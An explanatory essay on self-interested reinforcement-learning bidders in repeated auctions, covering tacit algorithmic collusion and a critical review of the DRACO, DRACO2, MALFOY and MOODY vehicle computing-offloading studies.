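# Self-interested reinforcement-learning bidders in repeated auctions: when they benefit the platform and each other

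## Repeated auctions, learning bidders and who can gain

An auction is a way to sell something when the seller does not know what the buyers would pay for it. Each buyer submits a bid. The bids determine the winner through an allocation rule and the price through a payment rule, both of which the seller publishes in advance. In a repeated auction, the same seller uses these rules to sell a series of similar items to the same buyers. Internet companies run billions of auctions a day, mainly to place advertisements and sponsored products, according to *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021). Carbon permits and wholesale electricity are also sold this way.

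An online advertising auction usually takes a fraction of a second. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) estimates from visitor counts that the website of The New York Times would sell over 25 million advertising views a day even with a single advertisement per page. People can't bid that fast, so advertisers use software. Some of these programs are learning bidders, which adjust their bids based on the rewards their past bids earned. The platform runs the auction and sets its rules. Even if every learning bidder pursues only its own reward, the platform and the other bidders may end up better off, or one side may only gain what another loses.

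### Auction formats

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 10 under the first rule and 7 under the second.

The merit of the second-price rule is that bidding the item's value to you is never worse than any other bid, whatever your rivals do. If a bidder values the item at 10, bidding more changes the outcome only when the best rival bid falls between 10 and its own bid, and then it wins at a loss. Bidding less changes the outcome only when the best rival bid falls between its own bid and 10, and then it misses a profitable purchase. Economists call bidding the value a dominant strategy, and the result goes back to William Vickrey in 1961.

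First-price auctions have no such shortcut. A bidder that bids its full value earns nothing even when it wins, so it has to bid less, and how much less depends on the others. Write G(b) for the probability that the best rival bid lies below b. A bidder with value x then expects to earn G(b)(x − b). A higher bid raises the first factor and lowers the second, and the best compromise satisfies

b + G(b)/g(b) = x,

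where g is the density of the best rival bid. In the textbook case of n bidders with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone bids the fraction (n − 1)/n of its value: half with two bidders, nine tenths with ten. A bid below value is therefore no sign of anything untoward in this format. Nor does it cost the seller money on average. With two such bidders the higher value averages two thirds, and the first-price winner pays half of that; the second-price winner pays the lower value, which averages one third. Revenue is one third either way.

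Many platforms sell several identical units, such as places on a server. The natural extension of the second-price rule gives the units to the highest bidders and charges each of them the highest losing bid. If two units are for sale and the bids are 10, 7 and 4, the first two bidders win and each pays 4. Honest bidding remains optimal if each bidder wants only one unit, because no winner's bid sets the price it pays. If a bidder wants two units, its losing bid for the second can set the price it pays for the first, so it has a reason to bid low for the second.

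In a reverse auction, the platform buys, suppliers make offers, and the lowest offer wins. Electricity markets and public procurement work like this. A supplier's gain is the payment minus its cost, and a suspiciously high offer is the counterpart of a suspiciously low bid in an ordinary auction.

### Revenue, surplus and welfare

Revenue is what the platform collects from the bidders. A bidder's surplus is the value of what it wins, minus its payment and any other cost it bears, such as delay. Welfare is the total value created, which equals the surpluses of all bidders plus the platform's revenue. If the winner values the item at x and pays p, welfare is (x − p) + p = x, so a change in price alone only moves money between the parties. Welfare changes only if a different bidder wins, an item goes unsold, or somebody's costs change.

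The usual benchmark for judging whether a price is low is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes it as the usual gold standard for competitive outcomes. The benchmark has to be the equilibrium of a single round, because the repeated game has many other equilibria, some with very low bids.

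Repetition also weakens the incentive to bid honestly in second-price auctions, even though each auction on its own rewards honesty. Platforms often set a reserve price, the minimum at which they will sell, and they can use past bids to estimate a profitable one. Nedelec and colleagues point out that a buyer who returns billions of times can lower future reserve prices by bidding below its value now, because the platform then underestimates how much the buyer is willing to pay.

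### How a bidding program learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The learning program, or agent, repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. For a bidder, the action is the bid and the reward is typically its surplus from the round. Everything outside the program counts as its environment, including the other agents, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Rawat also points out that economists try to recover people's preferences from their choices, whereas a reward function is specified from outside. A learning bidder is self-interested because an engineer defined its reward as its own gain.

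The bidder learns from the reward how well its own bid did, but usually learns nothing about the bids it did not make. It therefore has to explore, which means occasionally trying a bid that does not look best and risking a poor round. Otherwise it may never discover a better bid. Poor rounds cost money in a live market but not in a simulator, which is one reason companies do much of the training offline.

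Rewards also arrive over time, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later ones. A reward k rounds ahead counts γ^k times as much as one in the current round. Only the current round matters when γ = 0, while at γ = 0.95 a reward twenty rounds ahead still has a weight of about 0.36.

Q-learning, the simplest widely used method, shows how the pieces fit together. In its barest form the program keeps a table with one number per possible bid, its estimate of the long-run return from making that bid now. Most of the time it makes the bid with the highest number, and occasionally a random one. After each round it corrects the entry for the bid it made:

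new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × highest entry in the table − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Say α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, the item is worth 1, and the entry for a bid of 0.40 stands at 5.0, the highest in the table. If the bid wins a first-price auction the reward is 0.60, and the entry rises to 5.01. If it loses, the entry drops to 4.95. A run of losses pushes it below some other entry, and the program switches. (Other learning bidders work differently and minimise regret, the shortfall from the best fixed bid in hindsight.)

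Q-learning has been proved to find the best policy for a single learner in an unchanging environment, provided that it keeps trying every action and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. Two learners in the same auction violate the assumption of an unchanging environment, because each changes its bids as it learns. Suppose one bidder finds that 0.50 wins against a rival's bid of 0.40, and records a good return. The rival starts losing, explores, and moves to 0.55. The first bidder's 0.50 now earns zero, so the value in its table is out of date. When it changes its bid in response, the rival's table becomes outdated too.

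An independent learner is a bidder that trains only on its own reward and treats the other bidders as part of the environment. Convergence proofs for single agents require that the reward and the next situation depend only on the present situation and the agent's own action. With several learners, they also depend on how much the others have learned so far. The overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that independent learners may therefore fail to converge outside a few special settings, although they often perform well enough in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the same difficulty in recent systems, where an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy does not.

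Losing the guarantee need not hurt the learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each have a reason to betray the other, though both do better if neither does. An idealised form of independent Q-learning can keep changing its strategy in this game without ever settling, and still earn a higher average payoff than the game's only Nash equilibrium gives. The outcome in a given auction has to be determined by experiment or by a proof about that auction.

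### A lower price as a transfer

Two bidders each value one item at 1, and the platform receives whatever the winner pays. If the winner pays 0.95, the bidders share the remaining 0.05. If the winner pays 0.24, they share 0.76. The total is 1 in both cases, so the lower price shifts 0.71 from the platform to the bidders as a group.

The figures come from Q-learning programs that Banchio and Skrzypacz ran in second-price and first-price auctions, respectively. A joint gain is an outcome in which the platform and every bidder do better than in a stated comparison. No joint gain is possible here at any price, because the item always goes to a bidder who values it at 1, so learning can only change how that value is divided between the platform and the bidders.

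This kind of low price is an example of bid suppression, which means that bids settle below the one-round equilibrium, whatever the cause. Tacit collusion is a narrower term because it specifies the cause. Bidders keep their bids low without communicating and, on the definition many economists prefer, they do so because the others would punish any bidder who raised its bid.

A small calculation shows how such a threat could work. Let the two bidders choose among bids of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95 in a first-price auction, with a coin toss to break ties. If both bid 0.05, each earns 0.475 a round on average. A bidder that moves to 0.10 wins for certain and earns 0.90, once. Suppose the rival then bids 0.95 for ever after. The best reply is 0.95 as well, worth 0.025 a round. Stepping out of line pays only if

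0.90 + 0.025 γ/(1 − γ) > 0.475/(1 − γ),

that is, if the discount factor is below about 0.49. Bidders that give more weight to the future than that do better to keep the peace, and the low bids are then an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Researchers disagree about whether learning programs develop anything like this threat, and their differing definitions of collusion make the dispute harder to follow. Banchio and Skrzypacz call bids below values "tacit-collusive", whether or not there is punishment. This is harmless in their setting, where both values are 1 and the one-round equilibrium is 0.95, but by that definition the ordinary first-price bidding described above would also be collusive. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites the economist Joseph Harrington's stricter criterion, which defines collusion by strategies of reward and punishment rather than by the price level. The same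 paper shows that learners can keep prices high without punishment, so a test for punishment can miss a lasting overcharge. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) observes that high prices may also result from a simple failure to learn the best strategy. It reports that one popular algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reached large profits within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally.

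The most thorough test so far concerns sellers, whose high prices are the counterpart of bidders' low bids. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a simulation in which Q-learning sellers settled on high prices and seemed to punish any rival that undercut them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt that market, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, switched off the learning and examined the resulting strategies. Prices were about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When they forced one seller to undercut for a single period, the rival cut its price too, and in 98 per cent of pairs both prices then returned to their earlier levels, which at first looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

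But a forced price increase, which a cartel should welcome, set off the same price drop in 960 of the pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the most profitable deviation against each frozen partner, and it raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Cheating was therefore profitable despite the threat of a price drop, and prices stayed high because the sellers had never found the profitable deviation. When sellers from separate training runs were paired, 80 per cent of the price elevation disappeared, because the behaviour each seller had learned mostly worked only with its original partner.

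*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes the opposite view, that such sellers' strategies amount to an implicit code of punishments that a regulator or platform could dismantle. Its empirical support is the price pattern that Calvano and colleagues found, but the audit shows that this pattern cannot support that view. For table-based learners in that market, at least, the audit is the better evidence. Customers pay the same high price whether the threat of punishment sustains it or the algorithms are stuck there, and a platform facing suppressed bids loses the same revenue in either case. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, and it may matter in court. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the law generally requires an agreement for collusion, so coordination without communication is generally lawful.

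### When the total can grow

All sides can gain only if the outcome used as the baseline involves some waste. Congestion is a simple example. Two bidders each value a slot of computing time at 10, and one slot comes free each period. A bidder whose bid fails gets the next period's slot but loses 2 from the rejection, while a bidder that chooses to wait loses only 1.

If both bid at once, winning now is worth 2 more than losing, so each bids up to 2 and the price rises to 2. The winner ends with 10 − 2 = 8. The loser bears the penalty for rejection, takes the next slot unopposed and also ends with 8. The platform gets 2.

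If one of them instead waits while slots are free of charge, the bidder that goes first gets 10, the one that waits gets 9, and the platform gets 0. Welfare rises from 18 to 19 because a wait loses less value than a rejection. The bidders gain 3 units between them, 1 from reduced waste and 2 from the platform, which loses everything it had.

The platform can take part of the saving by setting minimum prices. With minimums of 1.6 for the current slot and 0.8 for the next, the platform and both bidders do better than in the clash. The bidder that goes first ends with 10 − 1.6 = 8.4, the one that waits ends with 10 − 1 − 0.8 = 8.2, and the platform collects 2.4.

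| Outcome | Bidder served now | Bidder served next | Platform | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid at once, no minimum price | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| One waits, slots free | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| One waits, minimum prices 1.6 and 0.8 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 19 |
| Both bid at once, minimum prices 1.6 and 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 18 |

The joint gain depends on the bidders learning to take turns. The last row shows what happens if they both compete for the first slot under minimum prices. The loser bears the loss from being rejected and then also pays 0.8, so winning now is worth up to 2.8. The bidders drive the price up to that level and end up worse off than without minimum prices, while the platform does better than in any other row.

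In a second-price auction, the orderly outcome is an equilibrium, but learning bidders may not reach it. Against a rival that is sure to bid 2.8 now, a bidder gets 8.2 by waiting and 7.2 by outbidding it. But the early slot is a slightly better deal at these prices, so each bidder would prefer that the other waited, and independent learners cannot discuss who should. Minimum prices of 1.7 and 0.7 would give both bidders 8.3 and still leave the platform with 2.4. Neither bidder would then prefer the other's slot, though one would still have to go second.

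### Questions for every case

Whether bidders gain depends on what they would have done otherwise. The minimum prices of 1.6 and 0.8 leave bidders jointly better off if they used to clash, but worse off if they had already learned to take turns at no charge. A study that reports only the bidders' final outcomes therefore cannot show whether anyone gained.

Whether a payoff of 0 is acceptable depends on the platform's goals. An operator that cares mostly about busy machines and short queues may accept it if the bidders are its own customers or departments. For an advertising exchange that depends on revenue, the same result would be disastrous.

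An outcome that benefits everybody is a finding about the auction if each program was trained only to maximise its own surplus. If the designers included the other bidders' or the platform's results in the reward, the programs shared a goal from the start, and their cooperation mainly shows that the training worked.

Finally, adding up the gains of the platform and the bidders may leave out others who lose. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* defines collusion by its harm to a third party, whose welfare falls below its level in the Nash equilibrium. In the simplest auction that party is the platform, but in real markets others could be harmed too. Nedelec and colleagues describe exchanges that sell newspapers' advertising space to specialised firms that bid on behalf of advertisers. The exchange and the bidding firms could both gain at the expense of the newspapers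 or the advertisers.

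## Vehicles that bid for computing capacity

A self-driving car has to interpret camera images and plan its path many times a second, which takes a lot of computing power. Replacing a car's computer after the car is sold rarely makes commercial sense. Instead, the car can offload a task, which means sending it by radio to a roadside computer, or via that computer to a larger computing site further away, and receiving the answer before a deadline. When many vehicles offload at the same moment, the computers run out of capacity and some of the tasks fail.

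Between 2022 and 2024, Jing Tan, Ramin Khalili and Holger Karl, joined at first by Artur Hecker, built a series of learning bidders for vehicles that compete for computing slots. In their simulations, fewer tasks fail and the platform's load is steadier once the vehicles have learned, so both the vehicles and the platform appear to benefit. How much can be learned from this about self-interested bidders depends on what the reward included and what the results were compared with.

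### What a vehicle earns and loses

Tan, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Making Decentralized Offloading Decisions*, introduced the earliest of these systems, DRACO. A roadside unit sells the free slots for each type of service in a second-price auction. A vehicle finds out whether it won, what the price was and how busy the computers are, but it never sees another vehicle's bid. It can also skip a round and try later. For one type of service, its reward in a round is

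u = α[x(v − p) − (1 − x)c] − (1 − α)q + W(1 − β).

Here α is 1 if the vehicle bids and 0 if it waits, and x is 1 if the bid wins.

- A winner earns v − p, the value of the task minus the price.
- A loser pays c, which stands for wasted transmissions and the trouble of bidding again.
- A vehicle that waits pays q, because its deadline draws closer.
- Every vehicle receives W(1 − β), where β is the share of computing capacity in use and W is a weight that the designers choose.

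Suppose a task is worth 10, the price is 4, losing costs 2, waiting costs 1, W is 2 and the computers are 75% busy. A winner then gets 6.5, a loser −1.5 and a vehicle that waits −0.5. (The original formula adds the waiting term, so q has to be a negative number there. It also deducts v whenever the price is zero. With room for everyone, a vehicle therefore earns nothing for getting its task done, and only waiting and load affect its reward.)

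A self-interested bidder would care about value, price and the costs of losing and waiting, all of which appeared in the slot example in the previous section. A vehicle also has some reason to dislike busy computers, since its next task may fail, but the designers added the load term to align the vehicles' interests with the platform's. The vehicles therefore share a goal from the start. Tan and colleagues report no run of DRACO with W set to zero, so we can't tell from their results how the vehicles would bid without the load term.

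### An equilibrium when there is room for everyone

Contention is low when there are at least as many free slots as requests. Every bid then wins and the price is zero. For vehicle i, only waiting and load remain in the reward:

u_i = −(1 − α_i)q_i + W(1 − Σ_j α_j ω_j / C),

where ω_j is the capacity that vehicle j's task takes up and C is the total capacity. Tan and colleagues prove that this is a potential game. Such a game has one function of everybody's actions, the potential, that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own reward whenever that player alone changes its action. Players who take turns improving their own reward therefore all push up the same function. With finitely many actions this has to stop somewhere, and it stops at a Nash equilibrium.

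The potential in this case is

φ = −Σ_j (1 − α_j)q_j + W(1 − Σ_j α_j ω_j / C).

If vehicle i bids instead of waiting, u_i and φ both change by q_i − Wω_i/C, which does not depend on the other vehicles. A vehicle should therefore bid if its penalty for waiting, q_i, exceeds W times its task's share of capacity, ω_i/C. The result is correct but easy to obtain, because the model leaves out the main difficulty of learning among other learners.

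The equilibrium also need not be good for the group. Suppose W is 1, a task takes up 2% of capacity, and the penalty for waiting is 0.05. A vehicle that bids gains 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. With 30 vehicles, each of the other 29 loses 0.02 through the load term, for a total loss of 0.58. The load enters the potential once but enters the vehicles' combined reward 30 times. The theorem for low contention therefore guarantees an equilibrium but no particular level of welfare.

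### An equilibrium when slots are scarce

When requests outnumber slots, the price becomes positive. For this case Tan and colleagues assume that W is small enough to ignore, and they look only at rounds in which every vehicle bids. A later journal paper gives the full proof for two vehicles and one type of service: Tan, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Network Resource Allocation through Auction*, show that the best bid has the form

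b = (v + c)/(1 + λ).

The number λ is zero if the vehicle's budget leaves it free to bid what it likes, and it grows as the budget gets tighter. With a loose budget the vehicle bids v + c, which is more than the task is worth to it, because winning also saves the cost of losing. A task worth 10 with a losing cost of 2 justifies a bid of up to 12. (This sits awkwardly with another step of the proof, which assumes that no vehicle ever bids above its value. Both can hold only if the budget is tight enough.)

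According to the theorem, an equilibrium exists and maximises welfare, which Tan and colleagues define as the bidders' total utility, excluding the platform's revenue. Even on that definition, unequal budgets can prevent welfare from being maximised. For example, two vehicles might value a slot at 10 and 8, and each lose 2 if its bid fails. With loose budgets they bid 12 and 10, and the slot goes to the vehicle that values it more. If a tight budget gives the first vehicle a λ of 0.5, it bids 8 and loses. Leaving prices aside, their total utility is then 8 − 2 = 6, instead of the 10 − 2 = 8 they would have had if the first vehicle had won.

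A further result is that the equilibrium also makes the best use of the computers if two more conditions hold. A task's value must rise linearly with the capacity it takes up, and every bidder must have some chance of winning. The first condition assumes that larger tasks are more valuable. This could easily be false in traffic, where a small calculation about braking may matter more than a large one about scenery.

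The more serious gap is that the proof for scarce slots covers only rounds in which everyone bids, so it leaves out waiting, which is how the simulated vehicles reduced congestion. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that budgets and costs remove the usual guarantee that honest bidding is best. The theory therefore does little to predict what learning vehicles will do on a busy road, and the case for a joint gain has to come from the simulations.

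### Learning by fictitious self-play

Each DRACO vehicle is an independent learner, although its reward contains a system goal. To soften the usual problem of rivals that change as they learn, the designers used fictitious self-play, in which a bidder learns two things side by side. A reinforcement-learning program looks for the best response to what the others currently do. A second program learns to imitate the bidder's own past behaviour, and so comes to represent its average habit. In round t the vehicle takes a mixture of the two,

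action = (1 − 1/t) × habit + (1/t) × best response.

The best response has a weight of 1 in round 1, 1/10 in round 10 and 1/100 in round 100. Later best responses therefore change the vehicle's behavior only slightly, so its rivals learn against a steadier opponent.

The reinforcement-learning half is an actor-critic method. One neural network, the critic, estimates the value V of the present situation S from the vehicle's own tasks, the number of bidders, the load and past prices. Another, the actor, proposes a bid and a waiting decision. After the round the critic calculates

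δ = u − ū + V(S′) − V(S),

where ū is a running average of past rewards and S′ is the new situation. A positive δ means that things went better than expected, and the actor shifts towards what it just did. The waiting decision is a number between 0 and 1. If it lies above a fixed threshold the vehicle bids, and otherwise the number determines how long it waits.

Fictitious self-play converges to an equilibrium in some classes of games, but this auction does not belong to any of them, as Tan and colleagues say. They justify the method on the grounds that it performed much better than reinforcement learning alone.

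### Thirty vehicles and one roadside unit

The main DRACO experiment had 30 vehicles, one computing site at the roadside and one further away. Capacity ranged from 50 to 230 units, and tasks had sizes of 3 or 30 units and deadlines of 50 or 300 milliseconds. Requests came in bursts, and each vehicle had a high or low budget, assigned at random. Tan and colleagues compared this system with one whose vehicles did not learn and all had the same fixed priority, so the platform served them in order of arrival. Both versions used the same load-balancing program to spread accepted tasks over the two sites.

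Learning reduced the share of failed requests by 40% on average. In one crowded setting, with 60 units of capacity, failures fell from 20% to 14%. With plenty of capacity, they fell from 2% to 1%. Learning also let the platform keep failures down to 2% with 38% less capacity when vehicles could repeat a failed bid only once.

The learning vehicles' advantage shrank when vehicles could repeat a bid up to five times, because a vehicle that keeps trying will often succeed without any skill. But repeated bids congest the radio channel, and learning vehicles made 32% fewer of them on average. Most of this reduction came at higher capacities.

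Much of the waste in the baseline came from outdated information, because the distant site's load changed before reports of it reached the roadside unit. When vehicles did not learn, the distant site swung regularly between overload and idleness. Learning vehicles spread their requests over time, which reduced these swings. Use of the distant site was up to 18% higher when capacity was tight, and the standard deviation of use fell by up to 21%.

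Some vehicles can do worse even when the average improves, so the results for individual vehicles matter more for judging whether there was a joint gain. At a capacity of 70 units, the whole distribution of failure rates moved down for both high-budget and low-budget vehicles, and the low-budget ones improved more. The low-budget vehicles seem to have achieved this by waiting. Vehicles that bid below the average waited longer than those that bid above it, for both long and short deadlines and at every capacity that Tan and colleagues examined. This comparison sorted vehicles by their actual bids, so the link to budgets is an inference, though a reasonable one.

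Waiting is the cooperative action in this auction. If a vehicle with 300 milliseconds to spare waits, it leaves a slot for one with only 50, even if it only wants a cheaper or surer slot later. The delay does little harm as long as the vehicle's own task meets its deadline. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Decision-Making* (Tan, 2023), the doctoral thesis that draws this work together, describes vehicles that compete when resources are scarce and cooperate towards a system goal when resources are plentiful. The reward largely explains that pattern. When capacity is plentiful, the price is zero and the load term is one of only two terms left in the reward, so a vehicle has little else to pursue.

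The baseline vehicles cannot learn, cannot raise their priority by bidding more, and do not time their requests, so comparing against them does not isolate the effect of learning. Wi-Fi devices already wait for random periods when a channel is busy, without any learning. Testing a group of vehicles that did the same would have shown how much of the 40% comes from learning and how much from not sending requests all at once. The baseline is fair for deciding whether a platform should replace first-come, first-served, but it cannot show that self-interested learning does better than a fixed rule for waiting.

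Tan and colleagues also tested the vehicles at a simulated four-way junction with a traffic light. They trained the vehicles in slow, light traffic, then moved them without further training to faster traffic with less computing capacity. The learners still had fewer failures than the baseline, so what they had learned carried over to conditions they had not trained in.

### Six bidders and a fairness score

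DRACO learns from the reward of each round, but winning now can leave a bidder worse off later because it uses up money or ties up equipment. In *Learning to Bid Long-Term*, Tan, Khalili and Karl (2022) therefore built DRACO2, which also accounts for a reward that arrives only at the end of a game. They tested it in two simple auctions with six bidders and a broker that does not learn.

Each game lasted 150 rounds, with one item auctioned per round. Bidders started with a pool of money, paid a small running cost every round, and paid a further cost whenever they bid and lost. A winner could not bid again until it had finished the service. A bidder that ran out of money took a penalty and started again. In the reverse auction, the broker bought a service and paid the winner its own bid price b times the service's duration d. In the second-price auction, the broker sold, and the winner's payoff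 was (b − p)d, where p was the second-highest bid.

DRACO2 adds two modules to the earlier method. A curiosity module gives the bidder a bonus for situations it cannot yet predict, so that it explores more. When the final reward arrives, a credit-assignment module weights each recent round by its relevance. The bidder then multiplies its payoff in each round by that weight.

In the first test, the bidders were fully selfish because the final reward was each bidder's own total payoff. Two bidders used DRACO2, two had only the curiosity module, and two used DRACO's short-term method. The DRACO2 bidders clearly outperformed the others, at their expense. When all six used DRACO2, their combined payoff was higher than in the mixed contest. However, only four reached the maximum, although an outcome existed that was best for each of the six.

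Tan and colleagues then replaced the final reward with a measure of fairness. Jain's index, a common measure in networking, is

J = (Σ x_m)² / (n Σ x_m²),

where n is the number of bidders and x_m is, in these studies, the total of bidder m's payments over the period. It equals 1 if all the payments are the same and 1/n if one bidder accounts for everything. If four of six bidders had equal amounts and the other two had nothing, it would be 4²/(6 × 4), or about 0.67. All six bidders receive the same score, so none can improve its own without improving everyone's.

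In the reverse auction, all six bidders did better with this signal than with the selfish one, and the index rose a great deal. Combined payoff also rose in the second-price auction. Tan and colleagues present this as a way to serve individual and common interests together, and it did so for the bidders. But the gain appeared only after the designers put a common goal into the reward, so it is evidence for the value of a shared goal more than for the merits of self-interest.

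Tan and colleagues define social welfare as the bidders' total payoff, and they measured payoffs and fairness but not what the broker spent. The broker pays the winner in the reverse auction. If all six bidders earned more, they may have wasted less on losing bids and penalties, which is a real saving, or they may have charged the broker more. Suppliers in a cartel often take turns winning contracts, and a cartel that did this evenly would score close to 1 on Jain's index. Nothing shows that the six bidders behaved like a cartel, but both explanations are consistent with higher payoffs and a higher index, so the experiment cannot establish a gain for the platform.

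In the second-price game, the payoff uses the winner's bid where it should use the item's value, so a winning bidder would have earned more by bidding higher. The usual reason to bid honestly therefore does not apply, and the results are weak evidence about other second-price auctions.

It is also not entirely clear how the fairness score changed the bidders' conduct. The credit-assignment weights, which add up to 1, measure how relevant each round was for predicting the final score, but not whether the round raised or lowered fairness. The score never enters the reward directly and only changes how much each of the bidder's own payoffs counts. The results clearly improved, but the design does not fully support the explanation that the bidders learned to value fairness.

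### Selfish long-term rewards at the junction

The journal paper with the full equilibrium proof also applies the long-term learner to the vehicles again, under the name MALFOY. Its most useful result on self-interest comes from the four-way junction, where Tan and colleagues trained one group of vehicles with only an immediate reward. Another group received the immediate reward plus, every 2,000 time steps, a reward equal to the vehicle's own total gain from the auctions since the last such reward.

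In new traffic of the kind they had trained in, the short-term learners had 18% fewer failures than vehicles without learning, and the long-term learners had 34% fewer than the short-term ones. The harder test had heavier traffic and less capacity, conditions the learners had not trained in. In that test, the short-term learners had 20% fewer failures than vehicles without learning, and the long-term learners had 23% fewer than the short-term ones, or about 38% fewer than vehicles without learning.

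Both groups had the load term in their immediate reward, so neither was purely selfish. But the added signal was the vehicle's own gain, and it made failures rarer across the system. This result is the best support in this line of work for the idea that a learner can help others by pursuing its own interest more patiently.

A selfish long-term reward helped at the junction, although it had hurt weaker rivals in the six-bidder games. One likely reason is that those games offered a single item in each round, so one bidder's win was immediately another's loss. At the junction, several requests can succeed if they arrive at slightly different times, so a far-sighted vehicle has more to gain from avoiding busy moments than from outbidding others during them. The vehicles at the junction also all used the same method, whereas the DRACO2 bidders did the most damage when they met rivals with a simpler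 one.

Tan and colleagues also varied the private value that each vehicle placed on its tasks and its cost of waiting, and found almost no effect on the vehicle's failure rate (the correlations were 0.008 and 0.007). They interpret this as robustness, because vehicles learn to make up for an unfavourable start. But it is an odd result for an auction, since the reason to auction slots instead of handing them out in turn is to give them to the bidders who value them most. If high-value tasks fail as often as low-value ones, the auction may reduce the number of failures without directing capacity to where it is worth most, and the reduction would then overstate the gain in welfare.

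### Vehicles with changing mixes of goals

The last system in the series, MOODY, makes the mixture of private and common goals explicit. In the version in *Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Khalili and Karl, 2024), a vehicle's private goals are a high surplus in each auction, net of the costs of losing and waiting, and a low failure rate over the long run. Its system goals are good use of the computers in the short run and fairness in the long run, again measured by Jain's index of payments. The reward is a weighted sum of the four goals. The two short-run weights add up to 1, as do the two long-run weights. Each vehicle's weights are private and change at random during the simulation. The simulation draws them uniformly, so system goals carry about half of the weight on average.

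Training alternates between two stages. In the inner stage, every vehicle starts from the same model, draws its own weights and learns for three steps. In the outer stage, a coordinator collects the direction in which each vehicle's model should change and uses the sum to improve the common model. After training, there is no coordinator. Each vehicle starts the test with a copy of the common model and learns separately, retraining briefly whenever its predictions of long-term reward become less accurate than their recent average.

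The outer stage aims to maximise the sum of all the vehicles' returns, but each vehicle's contribution reflects only its own return and leaves out how its bids affected the others. The common model is therefore closer to a shared way of bidding than to a shared goal, which comes from the system goals in the reward. A shared way of bidding can still matter a great deal. In the audit described in the previous section, learning sellers that had trained together kept prices high, and most of that effect vanished when they faced unfamiliar competitors.

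The test reused the junction, with heavier and more irregular traffic than in training and a sixth of the capacity. In separate runs, MOODY competed against DRACO2 and against a simpler learner that had only the actor-critic part.

| Bidders | Start of the test | Retraining during the test | Fairness index | Failure rate of MOODY in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOODY | Copies of one common model | Brief, when predictions worsen | 0.92 | n/a |
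| DRACO2 | Each trained separately on one combined goal | 10,000 steps at the start | 0.89 | 16% lower |
| Actor-critic only | Core learner without the later additions | None | 0.86 | 30% lower |

The differences in fairness are modest but not trivial. An index of 0.92 means that payments typically deviate from their average by about 29%, compared with 35% at 0.89 and 40% at 0.86. MOODY vehicles also earned 46% to 77% more utility than the others.

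Not all of this improvement can be credited to a better balance of goals, because the three groups in the table differ in their method, in how they start and in how much they retrain. The simplest learner faced a new environment without any retraining, so the 30% partly reflects the benefit of adapting. The comparison with DRACO2 is closer, but the common starting model and the timing of the retraining still separate the two.

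Tan and colleagues also mixed MOODY and DRACO2 vehicles at the junction in various proportions. The MOODY vehicles performed about as well as they did among themselves. The DRACO2 vehicles did better than they did among themselves, and the gap in failure rates between the two types halved. Fairness across the system also rose. The effect did not depend on the proportion, so even a few MOODY vehicles were enough.

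The newcomers lose nothing and the other bidders benefit. MOODY also worked among vehicles that did not share a model, which suggests that its success does not depend on sharing one. The other bidders probably benefit from reduced congestion, since a vehicle that times its requests well leaves more capacity for everyone, including vehicles that never learned to do so. These algorithms do not always help other bidders, however, because in the six-bidder games the most capable learners made the others worse off.

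Finally, Tan and colleagues found that changing a vehicle's weights hardly affected failure rates or fairness. Private and common goals may coincide at the junction, so that a vehicle pursuing only its own goals does as well as one that also pursues the system's. Tan and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and they report that low failure rates and high fairness tend to go together. Alternatively, three-step training on a common model may make all the vehicles behave much alike, whatever their current weights. Every vehicle they tested had learned from a model trained with system goals throughout. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training a whole population with the weights on those goals at zero.

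### What the platform receives

All these studies measure the platform's benefit by failures, load and fairness, not revenue. Tan's explanation is that a vehicle's payoff "does not have any practical implication" and only serves to steer behaviour. The prices in these auctions are signals more than money, which suits an operator that mainly wants tasks completed on existing equipment.

With real payments, the platform would lose revenue when vehicles take turns, as in the slot example. Tan and colleagues expect such networks to normally have spare capacity, and hence a price of zero. An operator that had to pay for its computers out of auction revenue would then collect nothing most of the time, and would be worse off whenever the vehicles improved their timing. It could set a minimum price, but none of these simulations includes one. Jain's index would not reveal the loss, because it stays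 the same if all payments fall by half.

The load results are also hard to interpret. DRACO rewards its vehicles for keeping utilisation low, but reports higher utilisation under pressure as a success. MOODY names high utilisation as a system goal, but its vehicles used between 5% and 14% less of the system than the others. Both results may be good, since higher utilisation can mean that computers are completing tasks that would otherwise fail, and lower utilisation can mean that the same tasks need less work. Stability is a clearer gain for the operator. Load varied 19% less with MOODY than with DRACO2, which makes it easier to plan how much capacity to buy.

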